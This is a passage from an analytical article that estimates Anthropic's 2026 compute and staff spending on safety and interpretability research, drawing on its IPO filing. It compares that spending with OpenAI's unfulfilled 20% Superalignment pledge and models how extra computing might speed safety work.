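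Anthropic's figures don't meet that standard yet. 凤凰网 reports that the company considers its measurements a prototype, and that comparisons between companies would need a common method and independent verification. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor the figures.

### A ceiling in dollars

To turn a share into money, one needs the size of the bill. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. As Hindustan Times explains, computing on this scale means specialised chips, data centres and power, both for training models and for running them for customers. The share registration has no figure for safety research, so the amount spent on interpretability computing has to come from a chain of assumptions:

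interpretability computing = total bill × research share × safety share × interpretability's share of safety

If half the bill went to research, 6% of that half would be about $268 million for all safety work over the six months. If a quarter of that went to interpretability, interpretability spending would have been about $67 million.

Research probably accounts for more than half of Anthropic's compute bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* notes that serving customers cost $2.38 billion and estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million. That leaves between $5.93 billion and $6.57 billion, or 66% to 73% of the bill, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. But Anthropic's lawyers and salespeople presumably use Claude too, and the company may not count that as AI research, so the research share could still be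 closer to half.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows interpretability's share of safety work. The last three columns try a tenth, a quarter and a half.

| Research share of the bill | All safety computing, at 6% | Interpretability, if a tenth | If a quarter | If half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $268 million | $27 million | $67 million | $134 million |
| 66% | $356 million | $36 million | $89 million | $178 million |
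| 73% | $394 million | $39 million | $98 million | $197 million |

The estimate depends much more on interpretability's share than on research's share. Raising research's share from 50% to 73% increases the estimate by less than half, while raising interpretability's share from 10% to 50% multiplies it by five. A figure between $30 million and $200 million would be unsurprising, and even $200 million is only 1.2% of revenue.

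The safety column is an upper limit only on the interpretability spending that Anthropic counts as safety work. Mixed projects and salaries would add to that amount. The table also applies a percentage from mid-July to spending through June 30.

In Anthropic's published tests, replacing a small classifier with a probe saved nearly 6% of the cost of running the model. If Anthropic had made that saving on all $2.38 billion of computing for customers, it would have saved about $137 million in six months, which is more than most of the interpretability estimates in the table. The real saving is probably smaller, because the filters may not cover every model. Even so, there is no reason to regard interpretability as a large drain on Anthropic's finances.

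The 6% also doesn't show whether Anthropic has kept its word. Amodei wrote in his 2025 essay that the company was "doubling down" on interpretability, and checking that would require a safety computing figure for 2025. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use cost at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025, about a fifth of the amount a year later. If Anthropic doubled its spending on safety computing over that year, from $178 million to $356 million, safety's share would have fallen from 15% to 6% because everything else grew faster. If the share was 6% in both years, that spending would have grown fivefold.

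### How many people do the work

Salaries make up more of the cost of research that needs little computing, but the best count of interpretability staff dates from April 2024. Chris Olah and his colleagues wrote in *Circuits Updates* that month that Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 people, and that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability anywhere. By those figures, Anthropic employed about a third of the field. The team had hired ten people during 2023, so it had at most about seven at the start of that year, unless several people had since left.

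Olah and his colleagues expected the team to grow substantially through 2025. They also announced a small working group on model designs that would be easier to interpret. The group would be part of both the interpretability team and the team that trains new models. Some members would contribute to both, so even an exact headcount would depend on how the company classified them.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi. If 1% of them worked on interpretability, the team would have 53 people, slightly more than Olah's estimate for the entire field two and a half years earlier. If each cost $1 million a year, including shares, the team would cost $26.5 million over six months. That is about as much as the lowest computing estimate in the table, so staff could account for half the cost of the research.

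Google DeepMind and OpenAI are harder to compare because neither publishes a regular count of its interpretability staff. Counting the names on their papers gives a poor estimate, since some authors work elsewhere, others spend most of their time on other work, and researchers move between the companies often enough that a paper can appear after its authors have left.

Safety is a better explanation than profit for Anthropic's early spending on interpretability. The team grew to 17 people during a period when, according to Amodei, the work "had no commercial value", so income from interpretability can't have paid for that growth. Anthropic might have hoped for later income, as drug companies do when they pay for research for a decade before they have anything to sell, but it gave its methods away.

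Continued spending is therefore poor evidence that the research has started to make money. Anthropic funded interpretability when the research earned nothing, and might keep funding it even if it never earned anything. The early programme was also cheap. At the same assumed cost per person, 17 people would have cost $17 million a year, excluding computing costs, so the decision to employ them doesn't show how much profit Anthropic would give up for the research.

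### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made a much larger commitment in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Interpretability was part of the plan because OpenAI wanted to search models' internals automatically for signs of trouble. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

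OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing capacity it had secured "to date" in July 2023, though many people remember the promise as a fifth of all its computing. The amount was therefore fixed. If OpenAI's total capacity had tripled every year, it could have kept its promise while the team's share fell from 20% to 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three.

By most accounts, OpenAI didn't keep the promise even in that form. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike, who later moved to Anthropic, wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing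 power.

In August 2024 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This differs from a promise to study how to control a more intelligent system, because company-wide safety efforts can include the filters on ChatGPT and the testing that every new model needs before release. Those costs grow with the business even if no one is doing research on control.

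The Superalignment team did produce interpretability research. OpenAI's June 2024 paper on the features of GPT-4 lists both Sutskever and Leike as authors, although both had left by the time it appeared. The episode shows that a company can announce a percentage, win credit for it, and leave outsiders dependent on former employees to learn what happened. Anthropic's 6% is less than the 20% OpenAI promised, but it describes computing that Anthropic had already used.

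### What spending would match the claims

Amodei wrote in 2025 that interpretability gets less attention than the constant stream of model releases but is "arguably more important". Nobody at Anthropic has proposed spending at least as much on interpretability as on building models. An equal split of the company's $5.93 billion would put almost $3 billion into interpretability in six months, over eight times the estimate for all its safety computing. Importance is also a bad guide to cost, since a hospital spends more on its most advanced scanner than on hand-washing, even though hand-washing may save more patients.

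The better argument that Anthropic spends too little comes from Amodei's own reasoning. He described a race to understand AI models before they become overwhelmingly powerful, so the relative pace of the two matters. In the sample week, Anthropic spent almost $16 on research computing for capability and mixed work for every $1 it spent on safety, which put far more computing into the side that Amodei said he wanted to slow down. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included Anthropic's "massive" internal spending on computing to speed up AI research in a list of complaints.

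Anthropic could afford to spend more on interpretability. It had $112.4 billion in cash and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The highest estimate in the table for six months of interpretability computing is less than 0.2% of its cash.

But cash can't immediately buy more computing power. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic's statement that it has always worked in a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", and reports that the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. For now, more computing for interpretability has to be taken from other uses. Anthropic earned about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar of computing it used to serve customers, so moving $10 million of that computing to interpretability could cost it $68 million in sales. Taking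 the computing from capability research wouldn't reduce sales at first, but it would delay new models.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on how much the researchers could do with the extra computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of AI research in which progress depends on both labour and computing:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

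Researchers need computing to find out which of their ideas work, and computing is useful only if researchers come up with experiments worth running. Doubling both researchers and computing doubles progress, but doubling the computing alone raises it by only 37%.

If Anthropic raised safety's share of research computing from 6% to 20%, the figure OpenAI made famous, without moving any staff, safety would have 3.3 times as much computing. By this formula, safety research would progress 72% faster. All other research would see its share fall from 94% to 80% and would slow by about 7%. On those numbers, someone who believes in Amodei's race should make the change at once.

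However, the formula describes research on improving AI software, and interpretability research may depend far less on computing. If the exponent on computing were 0.1 instead of 0.45, the same change would speed up safety research by only 13%. People who find the 6% scandalous and people who find it sensible are really disagreeing about this exponent, which neither side has measured.

The history of the field gives some support to a low figure. Sparse autoencoders are the interpretability method that can use the most computing. Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported in the same April 2024 update that the computing needed to train one grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Amodei guesses that a small model may hold a billion concepts, and finding them all would take about 33 times as many features as the 30 million Anthropic had found. If the training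 steps had to increase in the same proportion, training would take about 1,100 times as much computing.

A company that had spent heavily on computing for sparse autoencoders in 2024 would probably regret it, because simple probes detect harmful requests better than the autoencoders' features do, and the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both changed direction. A lack of good ideas limited those teams more than a lack of chips.

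Experienced researchers may have been just as scarce. The whole field had about 50 jobs in 2024, so no company could have hired 500 experienced interpretability researchers at any salary. OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire suggests that good ones were still hard to find in 2026. A company with Anthropic's money could train more, but new researchers need a year or two of training and experienced supervisors.

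The shortage of people is becoming a weaker excuse because AI agents now do some of the work. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means it could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with a person supervising. Agents run on computing, so more computing can give a safety team more labour as well as more experiments. If both rose by the same factor in Tadepalli's formula, the move from 6% to 20% would make safety research 3.3 times as fast instead of 1.7 times. Safety's larger share of agent-led research, 12%, suggests Anthropic's safety researchers have already found plenty for agents to do.

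OpenAI's experience suggests that whether managers turn down good projects is a more practical test than any percentage. Leike's team asked for computing power and, according to *Fortune*'s sources, didn't get it. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have made no comparable public complaint, but this is only weak evidence in the company's favour, since unhappy employees often keep quiet.

Acting on the commercial claim would require a different kind of spending. To create a "unique advantage" in industries that need explained decisions, Anthropic would need engineers to turn research tools into a product, lawyers who know lending rules, and salespeople who know lenders. Very little of that would count as research computing. Banks would see the result as a product for sale, but Anthropic's main offering for banks launched with links to source documents rather than explanations of the model's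 decisions. The computing figures don't settle whether Anthropic spends enough on interpretability for safety, but it is hard to find the spending that a serious plan to sell explanations would require.

Anthropic will soon have far more computing. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. If research still takes 66% of that, and safety 6% of the research share, safety work will get about $4.1 billion of computing a year, nearly six times the rate in early 2026. If safety researchers are short of people and ideas, they won't be able to use it all, and their share will fall even if no one cuts their budget. If the share holds and the spending produces results, a lack of computing was limiting safety research in 2026 more than Anthropic's defenders believed.
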